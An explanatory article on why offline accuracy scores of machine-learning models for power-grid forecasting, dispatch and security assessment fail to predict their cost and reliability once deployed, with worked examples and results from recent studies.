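# Why offline accuracy metrics fail to predict the deployed performance of AI models in power-system operation

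## What the models do in grid operation and what a test score assumes

Operating a power system means matching generation to consumption from minute to minute without letting any line, transformer or generator exceed its limits for long. A system operator, usually one organisation for a country or region, does this from a control room. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to help with this work for decades, and operators now use some of these models.

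Developers mostly compare such models by an offline metric, a score they compute on stored data while the model's output affects nothing. An operator cares about deployed performance: what the grid costs to run with the model in use, how often the grid exceeds its limits, how often customers lose supply, and how much work the control room has to do. A model can score well offline and perform badly once deployed. How that happens depends on what people and machines do with the output, which varies considerably between tasks.

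### The tasks, in the order of a day

Grid operators plan much of each day's operation the day before, starting with forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. A learned forecasting model uses recent demand or generation, weather forecasts and the calendar to predict demand or generation in megawatts (MW) for each hour or half-hour ahead, sometimes with a range around each figure. The British startup Open Climate Fix, for example, combines weather forecasts, satellite images and live solar readings for the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) dates research on neural networks for demand forecasting back to 1990. Software and engineers use the forecasts to choose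 generators and set the reserve, the generating capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors and failures.

Unit commitment is the decision about which generators will run. Operators usually make it a day ahead because a large thermal plant can need hours to start. It is an optimisation problem with an on/off variable for every generator in every hour, and a solver searches for the cheapest schedule that covers forecast demand plus reserve. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the Texas grid operator handles about 1,250 generation units, so a single day there could have up to 30,000 of these variables. A learned model takes in the forecast, the generators' costs or offers, and the list of units already running, then either proposes a schedule or suggests which variables the solver can fix in advance. The solver completes the schedule, staff approve it,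 and plant owners start their units.

Dispatch is the decision on how much power each running generator produces. Operators repeat it through the day, in many markets every five minutes. The underlying problem, optimal power flow (OPF), is to choose outputs p₁, p₂, … that minimise the total cost Σ cᵢ(pᵢ) while keeping supply equal to demand plus losses and every generator, line flow and voltage within its limits. An operating point that satisfies all the limits is feasible. A learned OPF model takes the demand at each point of the network and outputs generator settings in milliseconds, without running the optimisation. A conventional solver can use these settings as a starting point. Designs that rely more on the model send them to the generators, either directly or after a quick check.

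Grid operators turn to AI models for speed. ERCOT describes its security-constrained OPF, in which the dispatch must also withstand a list of possible failures, as so slow that staff have to limit the scope of their real-time studies. The workload is also growing. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of instructions NESO's control room issues to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000.

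While the dispatch runs, the control room repeatedly assesses security, which means judging whether the grid would survive a listed set of faults from its present operating point. A common standard is N-1 security, the grid's ability to keep operating within limits after losing any single component. Conventional software simulates the faults one after another. A learned classifier takes in voltages, flows and generator outputs and, for each fault, gives either a label of secure or insecure or a margin. If the result is bad, an operator changes the dispatch. Classifiers are attractive because they can cover more scenarios. In July 2026 Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, put the number of plausible grid scenarios in the billions and said that operators evaluate only a handful.

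Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line without adjusting any generator. They open or close breakers to change the grid's topology, meaning how its lines and busbars (the junctions inside a substation) are connected, which reroutes the power. A learned model for this corrective switching takes the state of the grid as input and outputs one or more switching actions. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward or penalty after each. In a control room, the model would suggest actions for an operator to accept or reject, whereas in research simulators it usually does the switching itself.

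Protection is the fastest task and the only one with no person involved. A relay measures current and voltage and trips a breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault. A learned model takes in the waveforms and outputs a fault signal, perhaps with the fault's type and location, and the breaker acts on it. One candidate use is finding high-impedance faults, such as a fallen conductor on dry ground, which draw too little current for an ordinary overcurrent relay to detect. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists neural-network detection of such faults among the emerging applications.

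Faster tasks use more frequent measurements. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* reports that ordinary control-room telemetry arrives at intervals of seconds, while phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current with synchronised clocks, deliver several readings per second.

### How developers score a model

Developers split their stored data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training data and use the validation data to choose between versions and settings. They set the test data aside until the end, so that the final score comes from cases that influenced neither step.

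Developers should split time-series data into training and test sets chronologically. If they shuffle the hours first, the training data will include the hours on either side of each test hour, which makes the test too easy. ERCOT keeps the data in time order for its tools that forecast battery charge and large flexible loads (big consumers that can cut their demand at short notice). It also retrains those models at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours, so their scores reflect the training routine more than any one fixed model. For OPF and security assessment, the data come mostly from simulation. Developers generate thousands of operating conditions, run a conventional solver or simulator on each, and hold back some of the results for testing.

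Three scores are usual for numerical outputs. Over n test cases, with yᵢ the actual value and ŷᵢ the model's output, they are the mean absolute error, the root mean square error and the mean absolute percentage error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / |yᵢ|

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the forecast, and RMSE weights large errors more heavily because it squares them. Suppose one forecast misses by 100 MW in each of four hours, and another is exact for three hours and misses by 400 MW in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 100 MW, but the first has an RMSE of 100 MW and the second has an RMSE of 200 MW. MAPE removes the units, so errors can be compared across grids of different sizes, but it grows very large where the actual value is near zero.

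ERCOT's forecast errors vary with the time of day. In what it calls a typical week, its forecast of large flexible loads had an MAE of 185 MW and a MAPE of 6.62%. The errors were 449 MW and 16.01% in the three evening hours that ERCOT reports separately, and 135 MW and 4.83% in the three morning hours. Its forecast of the charge held in batteries was more accurate in the evening, with a MAPE of 4.32% against 6.23% for the whole week.

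Dividing each MAE by its MAPE gives about 2,800 MW for the flexible loads in all three periods, and about 9,900 MWh for the batteries. Under the formula above, this ratio should change with the actual value, and the charge in a battery fleet normally varies a lot over a day. ERCOT seems to have divided by a fixed quantity instead, perhaps a capacity or a weekly average. That is reasonable, but it means two organisations can publish MAPEs that measure different things.

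For models that put out a label, the usual scores count cases. Let TP be the insecure cases that the model labels insecure, FN the insecure cases that it misses, TN the secure cases that it labels secure, and FP its false alarms:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If 50 of 1,000 operating points are insecure, a classifier that detects 40 of them and raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 96% and a recall of 80%.

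### Open and closed loop

All of these scores are normally measured in an open loop, where the model's output does not affect the grid or the model's later inputs. Replaying last winter's data through a forecasting model is open loop because the forecasts cannot change the recorded data. In a closed loop, an operator or automated system acts on the output, which changes the grid state and therefore the model's next inputs.

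Eastern Eye's *Why did Britain's grid operator make a rare call for extra power* describes an example from November 2026. On a Sunday night the operator, NESO, forecast that the next morning's supply margin would fall up to 1,388 MW short of what it wanted. It published a notice of the shortfall and sought about 800 MW of extra generation. Market participants responded. The estimated shortfall fell to 500 MW in a review before dawn and to 200 MW in a later one, and NESO cancelled the notice shortly after nine.

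Scoring Sunday's figure against Monday's margin would give an error of over 1,000 MW. Yet some of that gap, and possibly most of it, arose because the notice worked. Weather may also account for some of it, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. The same problem arises whether NESO produced the forecast with a learned model or with older methods, because the people who read the forecast act on it and change the margin.

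A feedback loop can also involve other control rooms. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. Beyond some point, the whole grid's performance began to decline. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to respond to the unexpected ones.

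### From a test score to deployed performance

Someone who picks a model by its test score makes an inference, usually without writing it down. Let f be a model, x its input and y the actual value, and let ℓ be an error measure such as the absolute error. The test score is

S(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the test data.

Now let a be the action that follows from the output f(x), and let C be its consequences: cost, violated limits, interruptions, work for the operators. Deployed performance is

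J(f) = the average of C(a, y) over the situations that arise while f is in use.

The inference is that if S(f) is lower than S(g), then J(f) will be lower than J(g). It replaces errors with consequences, and it replaces the test data with situations that may themselves depend on f. It needs six assumptions, at least approximately:

1. The error measure ranks models as their consequences would. If one forecast has a lower MAE than another, the generator schedules that operators base on it also cost less.
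2. Small errors leave the output usable. Generator settings that lie close to the optimum are feasible, or cheap to repair.
3. The average represents the rare cases that matter. A classifier with a good overall score also does well on the few operating points from which a fault would spread.
4. Future data resemble the test data. The name for a difference between the two is distribution shift.
5. The output does not change what the model predicts. A prediction that does influence its own outcome is a performative prediction.
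6. An error at one step does not worsen the next. A switching action that is slightly wrong at noon does not leave the model with a harder problem at five past.

How much each assumption matters depends on the task and on whether a person reviews the model's output before it affects the grid, as someone still does in most control rooms.

### Where such models are in use

ERCOT's white paper of August 2025 describes two machine-learning tools in live use in Texas, one that forecasts battery charge and one that forecasts large flexible loads. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast is the simple average of several models, most of them built on decision trees, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. The results are advisory and appear on an internal website where ERCOT staff look for problems in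 the market.

ERCOT is still developing a tool to detect faulty market prices, although the white paper also lists anomaly detection among the techniques it has deployed. The current rule-based system could miss some pricing errors for more than six months. ERCOT lists faster security-constrained OPF only as a potential use, and calls its assessments of such uses preliminary. None of the tools it describes as current sends instructions to a generator or a breaker. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining how a model arrives at its output. It reports that use across the industry ranges from minimal to full integration, citing a 2024 white paper by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America.

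In Britain, too, forecasting tools are further along than the other tools. Volta, NESO's control-room programme, was prototyped between April and June 2025, and NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* says it is meant to augment control-room operations and decision support. NESO's *Annual NIA Summary 2024/25*, a review of its innovation projects, lists Volta alongside the Grand Optimiser, a set of optimisation tools under development. Xinhua reports that these tools should improve how the grid directs power plants and batteries. In September 2026, the UK government said that some of NESO's AI tools already deliver operational value and others are in development.

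The broadest recent survey, Yu (2026), *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, is also British and drew on around 80 survey responses and more than 40 expert interviews. Respondents named smarter control and operation of the grid among the most prominent current uses, which could mean that AI does more than advise. But one of the two surveys went only to technology providers and research organisations, and Yu judges that AI's application "remains partial rather than systemic", with promising tools often staying in trials. She calls automatic action within set limits neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world. Her full review, Yu (2026), *AI deployment in electricity networks*, recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy and faster deployment of proven tools.

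RAND goes somewhat further, reporting that operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults, and predict supply and demand. Faults often must be isolated before a person can approve the action, so a model's output may take effect unchecked in this use. This need not contradict Yu, since a few such installations would not make autonomy commonplace.

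The situation elsewhere is similar, though there is less evidence. CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. Its working group then chose five uses for CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, partly based on their maturity: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion management. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out what PJM thinks is missing.

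Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that AI helps American utilities forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

Some of the most confident recent news about AI in power systems concerns planning rather than operation. PJM and the utility Duke Energy report success with AI in parts of the interconnection process, by which new plants get permission to join the grid, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same purpose. Engineers have time to check a planning model's output before anyone builds anything, but control-room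 operators may not have time for such checks. The US Department of Energy is also funding tools for operation, and POWER Magazine counts several among the 278 research projects the department announced in July 2026.

Learned models have most clearly entered routine grid operation in forecasting. According to an independent review cited by Xinhua, Open Climate Fix halved solar forecasting errors at NESO, Britain's grid operator, and so saved £30 million a year in reserve costs. The saving also depended on a decision outside the model, because a better forecast lowers reserve costs only if the operator then holds less reserve.

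## Forecast error and the cost of the decisions based on it

The first assumption behind a test score is that the error measure ranks models in the same order as the consequences of using their forecasts would. Whether this holds depends on what the operator does with the forecast, as the example of NESO's reserve shows.

### Quality and value

Weather forecasters have long distinguished a forecast's accuracy from its usefulness. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, defined a forecast's quality as how well it matches what happened, and its value as the economic or other benefit that decision makers get from using it. He also named a third kind of goodness, consistency, or how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement.

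MAE and RMSE measure a forecast's quality, but its deployed performance depends on its value. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality with little value. It also points out that forecasters can be right to deliberately over-forecast a rare event if missing it would be costly, because this raises the forecasts' value even though it lowers their quality.

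Murphy reported that the relationship between forecast quality and the value of decisions based on the forecast is nonlinear. It may not even be monotonic unless quality is measured in several respects at once, so a better score can go with a worse outcome. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) found the same problem with current weather models when it compared a machine-learning model with a conventional numerical one on several weather-dependent decisions. Some differences between the models appeared only in the decisions, and their ranking could change even between tasks that looked alike.

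### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

Suppose an operator schedules s megawatts for an hour and demand turns out to be D. If D is above s, the operator has to buy the missing energy at short notice or disconnect customers, at a cost of c_short per MWh. If s is above D, the operator has paid for generation it didn't need, at c_surplus per MWh. The expected cost is

E[cost] = c_short · E[max(D − s, 0)] + c_surplus · E[max(s − D, 0)]

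Now add one megawatt to the schedule. With probability P(D > s) it prevents a megawatt of shortage and saves c_short. Otherwise it adds a megawatt of surplus and costs c_surplus. Adding generation pays until the two sides balance:

c_short · P(D > s) = c_surplus · P(D ≤ s)

which gives

P(D ≤ s) = c_short / (c_short + c_surplus)

The best schedule is therefore a quantile of demand, a level that demand stays below with a given probability. If the two costs are equal, that probability is one half and the best schedule is the median, which also minimises the expected absolute error, so MAE is the right score in that case. But a blackout usually costs far more than an idle generator. If a shortage costs $1,000/MWh and a surplus costs $20/MWh, the probability is 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. An operator who schedules the median instead will be short in about half of all hours.

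The table below applies these two prices to four hypothetical forecasts. It gives each forecast's cost if the operator schedules exactly the forecast amount, and its cost if the operator first adds or subtracts the best fixed margin.

| Forecast | Errors | MAE | RMSE | Cost per hour, no margin | Cost per hour, best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW under or over, equally often | 100 MW | 100 MW | $51,000 | $2,000 |
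| B | 50 or 250 MW over, equally often | 150 MW | 180 MW | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| C | exact in 95 hours of 100, 1,000 MW under in the other five | 50 MW | 224 MW | $50,000 | $19,000 |
| D | exact in 95 hours of 100, 1,000 MW over in the other five | 50 MW | 224 MW | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A has a lower MAE than B, but using its forecasts costs the operator 17 times as much, an average of $51,000 an hour compared with $3,000. With A, the operator has a shortage costing $100,000 in half the hours and a surplus costing $2,000 in the other half. With B, the operator is never short. The difference disappears if the operator adds 100 MW to every forecast from A and subtracts 50 MW from every forecast from B. Both are then exact half the time and 200 MW too high the other half, at an average cost of $2,000 an hour. A and B therefore contain equally useful information for this operator, and the $48,000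 gap came entirely from how the operator used it.

C is harder to correct, even though its MAE is half of A's. A margin of 1,000 MW removes the five shortages but leaves a surplus of 1,000 MW in the other 95 hours, which costs $19,000 an hour when averaged over all 100 hours. A smaller margin would be worse, because each megawatt adds $19 an hour in expected surplus costs but saves $50 in expected shortage costs. The operator cannot tell in advance which five hours will have shortages. If they all fell on foggy mornings, for example, the operator could add the margin only when fog was likely.

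RMSE ranks C last among the first three, but it can't distinguish C from D because squaring an error removes its sign. Even with its best margin, C costs 19 times as much as D.

A developer can avoid some of this by weighting each megawatt of shortfall at $1,000 and each megawatt of excess at $20 when scoring on the same test data. The weighted score is as easy to compute as MAE, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the two prices are. On a real grid, the cost of a missing megawatt varies with the hour, the generators already running and the lines with spare capacity. Researchers have therefore started to compute the cost with a full scheduling model.

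### Choosing between forecasts by cost

Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2025), in *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment*, studied an operator who buys two wind forecasts and must combine them. They added six 400 MW wind farms to a standard test network with 24 buses, or connection points. They used the combined forecast in a day-ahead optimisation to choose which generators would run. A second optimisation adjusted the generators' output to the actual wind and could disconnect customers (load shedding) at a penalty of $25,000/MWh.

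The conventional method of combining the two forecasts gave more weight to the one with the lower RMSE. A second method chose the weights that minimised the total cost of both stages over a year of data. The second method's combined forecast was slightly less accurate, with an RMSE of 0.382 against 0.379, but it reduced the cost of operating the grid by $33,164 a day, or about 1.8%.

The cost-based weights saved only $7,671 a day, or about 0.4%, compared with simply averaging the two forecasts. Some of that saving may be luck, because tiny changes in the weights shifted the cost erratically. Running the grid cost about $1,814,700 a day with a weight of 0.500 on the first forecast, but $1,805,200 with 0.495 and $1,807,000 with 0.502, although these mixes are practically the same forecast. The small change was probably enough to switch a whole generator on or off.

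Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth also set one parameter of their algorithm by picking the value with the lowest cost in testing, which biases the result in the method's favor. With load shedding priced at $25,000/MWh, avoiding just 1.3 MWh of it a day would account for the whole $33,164. On a much larger model, the 2,736-bus Polish grid, weights from a year of data saved $606 a day, or about 0.5%, compared with plain averaging.

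### Training a forecaster on cost

Choosing the mix of two forecasts means adjusting a single number. Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to every parameter of a forecasting model, so that training reduces the cost of the resulting decisions instead of the forecast error. Xu and Teng (2026), in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, describe the training loop for dispatch followed by a correction in real time:

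1. The model, with parameters θ, turns its inputs x into a forecast ŷ = f(x, θ).
2. A solver finds the cheapest schedule z* for that forecast.
3. A second optimisation takes this schedule as given, puts in the actual demand and generation, and finds the cheapest way to balance the grid. This gives the realised cost C.
4. The training program works out how C would change with each parameter, moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers C, and goes on to the next batch of data.

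The fourth step uses the chain rule:

∂C/∂θ = ∂C/∂z* · ∂z*/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂θ

The factors, from right to left, describe how the forecast responds to the parameters, how the schedule responds to the forecast, and how the cost responds to the schedule. Ordinary neural-network software computes the rightmost factor. The middle one is harder to compute because a solver normally returns only a schedule, without showing how it would change with a different forecast.

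Researchers calculate ∂z*/∂ŷ, the derivative of the optimal schedule with respect to the forecast, from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that an optimal schedule satisfies. Roughly, they mean that no small change within the limits would make the schedule cheaper. If the forecast shifts slightly, the schedule has to shift so that the conditions still hold. Differentiating the conditions gives a system of linear equations whose solution is ∂z*/∂ŷ.

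In the one-hour problem above, one more megawatt in the forecast saves $1,000 in an hour with a shortage and costs $20 in an hour with a surplus. Training therefore pushes the forecast up until only one hour in 51 is short, which is the 98% quantile again. So the model learns the safety margin by itself. Unlike a fixed margin, the learned margin can be larger for foggy mornings than for clear ones if the model's inputs distinguish them.

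Decision-focused learning needs a schedule that changes smoothly with the forecast, so it is easier to use for dispatch than for unit commitment, which involves on/off decisions. Most small changes in the forecast leave those decisions unchanged, but at certain points one more megawatt starts a generator, so the derivative is either zero or undefined. Even without on/off variables, Xu and Teng note that a purely linear scheduling problem can have more than one valid gradient, which makes training unstable. Training also goes badly from a random start, when the forecasts are so poor that the gradients are huge. Developers therefore often train on squared error before switching to cost.

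Some control-room operators already bias forecasts by hand. Xu and Teng mention that those at the California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, may deliberately adjust load forecasts so that more generators can change their output quickly.

### Two tests of cost-trained forecasts

In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a microgrid, a small local network with solar panels and a battery, at the Politecnico di Milano. A program sets the battery's charging and discharging schedule a day ahead, using a forecast of demand and a forecast of solar output, and can't revise it later. If the forecasts are wrong, the microgrid can only trade with the main grid, waste solar power or shed load. Shedding load costs €4 per kWh, while buying power costs €0.23 per kWh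 on average.

The study trained one pair of forecasters on squared error and another on realised cost, then simulated 64 test days using recorded data. It ran the whole experiment twice, once with a 40 kW connection to the main grid and once with an 18 kW connection.

| Connection | Forecasts | Load MAE | Solar MAE | Total cost | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | trained on error | 1.945 kW | 0.471 kW | €1,887 | 20.4 kWh |
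| 40 kW | trained on cost | 2.408 kW | 0.495 kW | €1,815 | 0 |
| 40 kW | perfect | 0 | 0 | €1,755 | 0 |
| 18 kW | trained on error | 1.945 kW | 0.471 kW | €2,859 | 279.4 kWh |
| 18 kW | trained on cost | 2.101 kW | 0.738 kW | €1,984 | 33.5 kWh |
| 18 kW | perfect | 0 | 0 | €1,772 | 0 |

The cost-trained forecasts were less accurate in every comparison but reduced the bill by 3.78% with the 40 kW grid connection and 30.60% with the 18 kW one. They overestimated demand at critical times, so the battery was charged when a peak came. The microgrid could usually cover an underestimate by importing more power when it had 40 kW available, but with 18 kW it often had to shed load.

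The saving comes entirely from avoided load shedding. With the wide connection, the error-trained forecasts led to €81 in shedding penalties, more than the total saving of €71, so other costs must have risen by about €10 with the cost-trained forecasts. With the narrow connection, the cost-trained forecasts avoided €983 in penalties and saved €875 overall. Dividing the extra costs by the energy not shed shows that the cost-trained schedules would be cheaper as long as shedding cost more than about €0.50 per kWh, roughly twice the purchase price. The conclusion that the less accurate forecasts were better therefore doesn't depend much on the €4 penalty, although the 30.60% figure does.

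The error-trained forecasts also had no safety margin, so the comparison resembles the one between A and B before the operator corrects them. A fixed margin on the demand forecast might have closed part of the gap.

*The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (Manoharan, 2026) used a model that predicted the mean and standard deviation of renewable output in each zone of two European grids. The schedule counted on the mean minus a margin of one standard deviation. A shortfall cost 80 units and a surplus cost 5. Manoharan trained the model either on realised cost or on the energy score, which measures the error of forecasts that give a range of outcomes for several places at once.

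Training forecasts on cost made dispatch 2.82% cheaper on a four-zone German grid, although their energy score was 18.5% worse. On a nine-zone grid covering Germany and its neighbours, the saving was 3.31%, rising to 5.19% with renewable output doubled. The margin was one standard deviation in every case, which may not have suited the forecasts trained on the energy score. As in the microgrid study, nobody tested how much a better margin would have achieved.

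Manoharan also added progressively larger rewards for accuracy to the cost-trained model. The energy score improved by 12%, while the cost changed by less than 0.1%, in no consistent direction. Each setting had only one training run, and all but the first model were trained on a mixture of cost and accuracy. The result suggests that developers can sometimes improve accuracy without benefiting the operator, though it doesn't show that accuracy is worthless.

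Forecast errors in neighbouring zones tend to occur together, and forecasters put considerable effort into reproducing this pattern. Manoharan's main experiment, an ablation, measured how much the pattern affects cost. He shuffled the recorded errors separately for each zone, which broke the connection between zones but left each zone's forecast unchanged. Keeping the connection reduced costs by at most 0.5% with errors of realistic size, and by 0.64% with errors eight times as large. He had decided beforehand that anything below 1% would be too small to matter in practice. The experiment covered one period at a time, and a version with four consecutive periods gave similar results.

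### When better accuracy does lower the cost

Accuracy still matters in these experiments. When Saleptsis and colleagues replaced the error-trained demand forecast with the actual demand, the cost fell by 3% with the wide connection and 15% with the narrow one. Replacing the solar forecast with the actual output cut the cost by 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. In Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth's experiment, even mixing forecasts with RMSE-based weights saved $6,884 a day compared with the better single forecast.

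A lower MAE always means a lower cost if the new model reduces every error by the same proportion and costs are proportional to the errors. Halving every error then halves the cost, with or without a margin. Forecast A with errors of 50 MW instead of 100 MW would cost $25,500 an hour without a margin and $1,000 with the best margin. Ranking models by MAE goes wrong when a model improves some errors at the expense of others, for example by doing better in many quiet hours and worse in a few tight ones. Conversely, the cost-trained pair in the microgrid with the wide connection was cheaper than the error-trained pair on only 37.5% of days, but it saved a lot on the bad days and lost only a little on most days.

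It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a national grid. Xu and Teng list nine earlier studies of decision-focused learning in power systems. Four modelled no network, and the largest network in the other five had 14 buses. Xu and Teng's own study used a system with 118 buses and 34 conventional generators over a full day, which they believe is a first for this type of training. The Texas grid still has many times more generators.

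Computing time is one reason the test systems are small. With the usual software, one pass through the training data took Xu and Teng about 39 minutes, which they cut to about 10. Manoharan's cost-trained models took 5 to 40 times as long to train as his accuracy-trained ones. Xu and Teng also found that changing only the software and solver settings, with the same data, forecasting model and random seed, moved the final cost by up to 0.6%, which is a reason to be careful with reported savings of well under 1%.

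A more basic objection is that a cost-trained forecast is only as good as its cost model. When Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth left the network's line limits out of the training, the resulting weights cost $2,139 to $5,666 a day more than plain averaging. Manoharan's saving shrank from 3.31% to 2.76% when he doubled the price of a shortage. He also cites Zhou and colleagues' study of a 14-bus grid with reserves and real-time correction, where the saving was only 0.80–2.02%. He suggests that real-time correction absorbs some of the errors his own model penalises in full.

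The forecast also becomes specific to one decision. Saleptsis and colleagues produced two forecasters for the same car chargers, one for each size of grid connection. An operator who upgraded the connection would have to retrain the model, and anyone using its output for another purpose, such as maintenance planning, would get a deliberately exaggerated figure. In Murphy's terms, such a forecast lacks consistency. One alternative is to publish the full range of likely outcomes and let each user choose the quantile that fits their costs.

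### Regret against a perfect forecast

Researchers who compare forecasts by cost often report regret, the extra cost that the forecast errors caused:

regret = cost with the forecast − cost with a perfect forecast

Running the same scheduling program with the actual demand and generation in place of the forecast gives the second term. In the one-hour example, this term is zero because decisions based on a perfect forecast incur no cost, so the costs in the table are already regrets.

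Most of the bill on a real grid is unavoidable, so differences between forecasts look small as a percentage of it. Regret is the part of the bill that better forecasting could eliminate. In the microgrid, training on cost saved 3.78%, which cut the regret by more than half, from €132 to €61. With the narrow connection, the regret fell from €1,088 to €213.

Regret also separates the cost of forecast errors from the cost of a limited network connection. Reducing the connection from 40 kW to 18 kW added only €17 to the bill with perfect forecasts, but €973 with the error-trained forecasts. The larger connection had kept most of the forecast errors from raising the bill.

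Regret computed on stored data is still an offline metric. Like total cost, it depends on the assumed prices, so it is worth reporting for several shortage prices. A total can also obscure a few very expensive days, and load forecasters have separate tail measures for this problem. With the narrow connection, the regret of the error-trained forecasts reached €70–80 on single days.

The comparison is fairer if each forecast first gets its own best margin, chosen on the validation data. Otherwise a developer may spend weeks retraining a model like A when the operator only needed to add 100 MW.

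## Small prediction errors and violated network limits

A 1% error in a forecast usually costs the operator a little money, but a 1% error in generator settings may make them unusable. The cheapest dispatch tends to run some line or generator exactly at its limit, so a small error can push it over. This makes optimal power flow (OPF) an awkward task for a regression model, which learns to predict values close to the correct ones but is about as likely to err on the wrong side of a limit as on the right one.

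### Why the cheapest dispatch lies on a limit

Suppose a town needs 150 MW. A distant power station produces at $20/MWh and a local one at $50/MWh, but the line from the distant station is rated at 100 MW. The cheapest dispatch takes 100 MW from the distant station and 50 MW from the local one, and costs $4,500 an hour. The operator would buy more of the cheap power if the line could carry it, so the line is full.

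Suppose a learned model predicts this dispatch with an error of 1%, equally often too high and too low. With 99 MW on the line, the hour costs $4,530 and every limit holds. With 101 MW, the hour costs $4,470, but the line exceeds its rating. MAE counts both errors as 1 MW. The average cost also matches the optimum, even though the line is overloaded half the time. Any dispatch that costs less than the true optimum must violate a limit somewhere.

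Large grids often have many lines and generators at their limits at once. If prediction errors are independent and each of 20 such limits has an even chance of being violated, the chance that all 20 hold is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Independence is a simplification, since one model produces all the errors and the lines belong to one grid. If all 20 errors always had the same sign, all 20 limits would hold together half the time. But if two lines at their limits share a fixed total flow, any error in how that flow is split overloads one of them.

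A developer can add a margin, as an operator can with a forecast. Aiming for 99 MW in the example would prevent every overload and raise the cost by $30 an hour, or 0.67%. But the margin has to cover the model's largest error, which MAE doesn't measure. If the model is nearly always exact but occasionally 10 MW too high, a safe margin costs $300 an hour.

The list of binding limits also changes with demand. If the town needed only 90 MW, the line rating wouldn't matter and the distant station would supply everything. The rule that links demand to the cheapest dispatch therefore has a kink at 100 MW. A large grid has many of these kinks, and a model fitted to a limited number of examples tends to get the dispatch wrong near them.

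### A benchmark of 13 methods

Researchers study two versions of the problem. AC-OPF uses the full equations for alternating current, in which the power entering the network at bus i is

pᵢ = |vᵢ| Σⱼ |vⱼ| (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Here |v| is the voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between two buses, and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which oscillates between generators and loads without doing useful work but affects the voltages. DC-OPF, despite its name, is a linear approximation of the alternating-current problem. It fixes the voltages, ignores losses and assumes small angles. This makes it much easier to solve, but a dispatch that is feasible in the DC version can violate limits on the real grid.

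In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared 13 learned methods on one or both versions, using standard test systems with 30, 118 and 300 buses. They varied demand at random, ran a conventional solver on each case and kept only the cases it could solve. Each method had 10,000 cases for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The methods belong to three families:

- Data-driven methods learn to copy the solver's answers. They are linear regression, an ordinary neural network, and a graph neural network whose structure follows the grid's connections.
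- Physics-informed methods also take the grid's limits or the optimality conditions into account during training, mostly through penalties. One of them learns by reinforcement learning.
- Hybrid methods correct or complete the model's output with a conventional calculation.

For the AC version, most of the models predict the voltage at each generator bus and the output of every generator except one. A power-flow calculation then computes the other voltages and flows. The remaining generator, called the slack generator, supplies whatever power is needed to balance the grid, so errors in the other generators' predicted outputs accumulate there.

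The benchmark reports error as MAE, in percent of average generator output, and the cost gap as the percentage difference between the cost of the predicted dispatch and the solver's. To measure violations, Liu and colleagues took the worst violation of each type in each test case, averaged these across cases, and added the averages. This sum mixes units, so a voltage 5% outside its range adds 0.05, the same as a generator 5 MW over its limit (at the usual base of 100 MVA), although the voltage problem may be far more serious.

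The table shows five methods on the 300-bus DC system.

| Method | Error | Violation score | Cost gap | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with penalties | 1.170% | 0.550 | 0.019% | 0.5 ms |
| The same, with its output projected onto the limits | 1.333% | 0.000 | 0.564% | 11.3 ms |
| Ordinary neural network | 1.789% | 0.991 | −0.152% | 0.5 ms |
| Linear regression | 2.413% | 0.490 | −0.003% | 0.1 ms |
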